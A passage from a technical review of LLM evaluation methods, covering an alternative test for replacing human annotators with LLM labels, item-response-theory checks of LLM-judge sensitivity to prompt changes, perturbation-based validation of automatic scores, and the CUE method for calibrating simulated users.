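A more practical objection is that the original test requires the same people to label all the answers. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three designers of the original test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet its requirements.

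Their replacement works with any dataset that has at least three labels per answer. A program repeatedly draws a random set of answers and, for example, three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label and calculates the change in Krippendorff's *α*, a measure of agreement among the labels. The LLM passes if the evidence shows that disagreement grows by less than 10%. If *α* is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44 with the LLM's labels included, so *α* must stay above 0.56.

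Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though this figure may be slightly too high because each model had several chances to pass.

The test compares the LLM with a typical annotator from the whole pool, so an LLM can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. If 10% of a chatbot's users want very different answers from the rest, an LLM whose scores don't reflect their preferences could still pass. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, which requires enough labels from each group.

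Neither test suits a raw similarity score unless the developer first converts it to the annotators' scale.

### Checks that need few or no human labels

A judge is unreliable if trivial changes to its prompt change its ratings, regardless of how people rate the answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here, answers take the place of students and versions of the judge's prompt take the place of questions.

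The judge rates every answer with four prompts: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The statistical model assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality, *θ*, and that:

probability of a rating of at least *k* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ)))

The threshold *β*ₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of being rated *k* or higher, and *α* (unrelated to Krippendorff's *α*) determines how steeply that chance rises with quality near the threshold. Each prompt has its own *α* and thresholds. If *α* is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of being rated at least 4. If typing errors in the prompt raise the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

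Choi and colleagues require a judge to pass two checks before they compare it with people. At least 70% of the variation in the estimated qualities must reflect differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The spread in estimated quality among answers with the same rating must also be similar for every prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of no more than 10% of its average.

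None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but failed for coherence because small changes in the prompt had too large an effect. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural chatbot replies sounded, detailed instructions reduced the variation across prompts from 28% to 10%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1%. For GPT-4o-mini, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions increased the variation from 21% to 47%.

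The main objection is that a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always prefers long answers could pass both checks, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't represent such biases. Their later comparison with people doesn't fully solve this, because it measures whether the judge and the human raters produce similar distributions of quality. A judge that gave the right number of high ratings to the wrong answers could still do well. Developers therefore still need the correlation between judge and human ratings on individual answers, which was only about 0.2 to 0.5 in the text tasks.

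Eigler and colleagues test similarity and other automatic scores without human labels by damaging reference answers. A language model rewrites each reference at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe fabrication (5). A good score should fall as the damage increases, so they use the correlation between scores and damage levels in place of the correlation with human ratings.

To test this, Eigler and colleagues ranked several versions of seven scores, including BLEU, BERTScore and COMET, by both kinds of correlation and calculated Spearman's *ρ* between the two rankings. On questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian regional knowledge, asked in the original languages, *ρ* ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. On summaries, it was 0.83 when Qwen 3 damaged the texts but only 0.04 when Llama 3.3 did, with labelled examples in both prompts. On translation from English to Czech, it ranged from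 0.28 to 0.49. The method can therefore be a good substitute for human labels in question answering, but a developer with a new task would need some human labels to check whether it works there.

The method assumes that the language model produces the requested amount of damage and that people would rank the damaged answers in the same order. It tests only the errors that the researchers describe in the prompt. The test may also be circular, because a score may do well if it relies on a model similar to the one that damaged the texts. Eigler and colleagues consider this serious mainly when the same model also acts as an LLM judge, which they avoided.

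### Matching simulated users to real conversations

Recorded human conversations can also improve a simulated user. Fine-tuning on them helped in ChatBench, and Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators to rate each reply. Both methods change the model that plays the user. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) leaves that model unchanged and gives it better instructions.

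Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE) is a system that turns a recorded conversation into an embedding of how the user behaved. A small language model then converts the embedding into written instructions about behaviour and style, and the system adds eight example messages from similar users. CUE can also generate new embeddings that represent plausible users who were not in the data. It learned how people differ from ordinary simulators by comparing real users' messages with the replies four simulators would have written at the same point.

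CUE's training doesn't include success rates. Kantharuban and Mueller checked these afterwards against 483 human conversations from the Sim2Real study of customer service, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate with simulated users differed from 61%.

| Model playing the user | Standard simulator | CUE, imitating the recorded users | CUE, newly generated users |
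|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 12 |

CUE helped with Gemini, made no real difference with GPT and considerably worsened Llama. It did better than most other ways of adding a persona, several of which increased the error. The personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, for instance, made Gemini's behaviour the most human-like by one measure, but put its success rate 34 points away from the real one.

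When CUE imitates a recorded user, it has access to the whole conversation, including the assistant's messages, so its instructions might reveal how the conversation went. The training discourages this but can't rule it out. Such a leak is unlikely to explain the success rates, because newly generated users, who have no recording, gave almost the same results. It is a greater concern for predictions about individual conversations, where CUE with Gemini matched the real outcomes somewhat better than the standard simulator (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.56).

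The main objection is that all 483 conversations were with one agent. A developer who has recorded conversations with an old agent wants to know how people's conversations with a new one will go, and whether the new one is better. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that they haven't tested whether CUE ranks agents in the same order as people do. That test would require human conversations with several agents.
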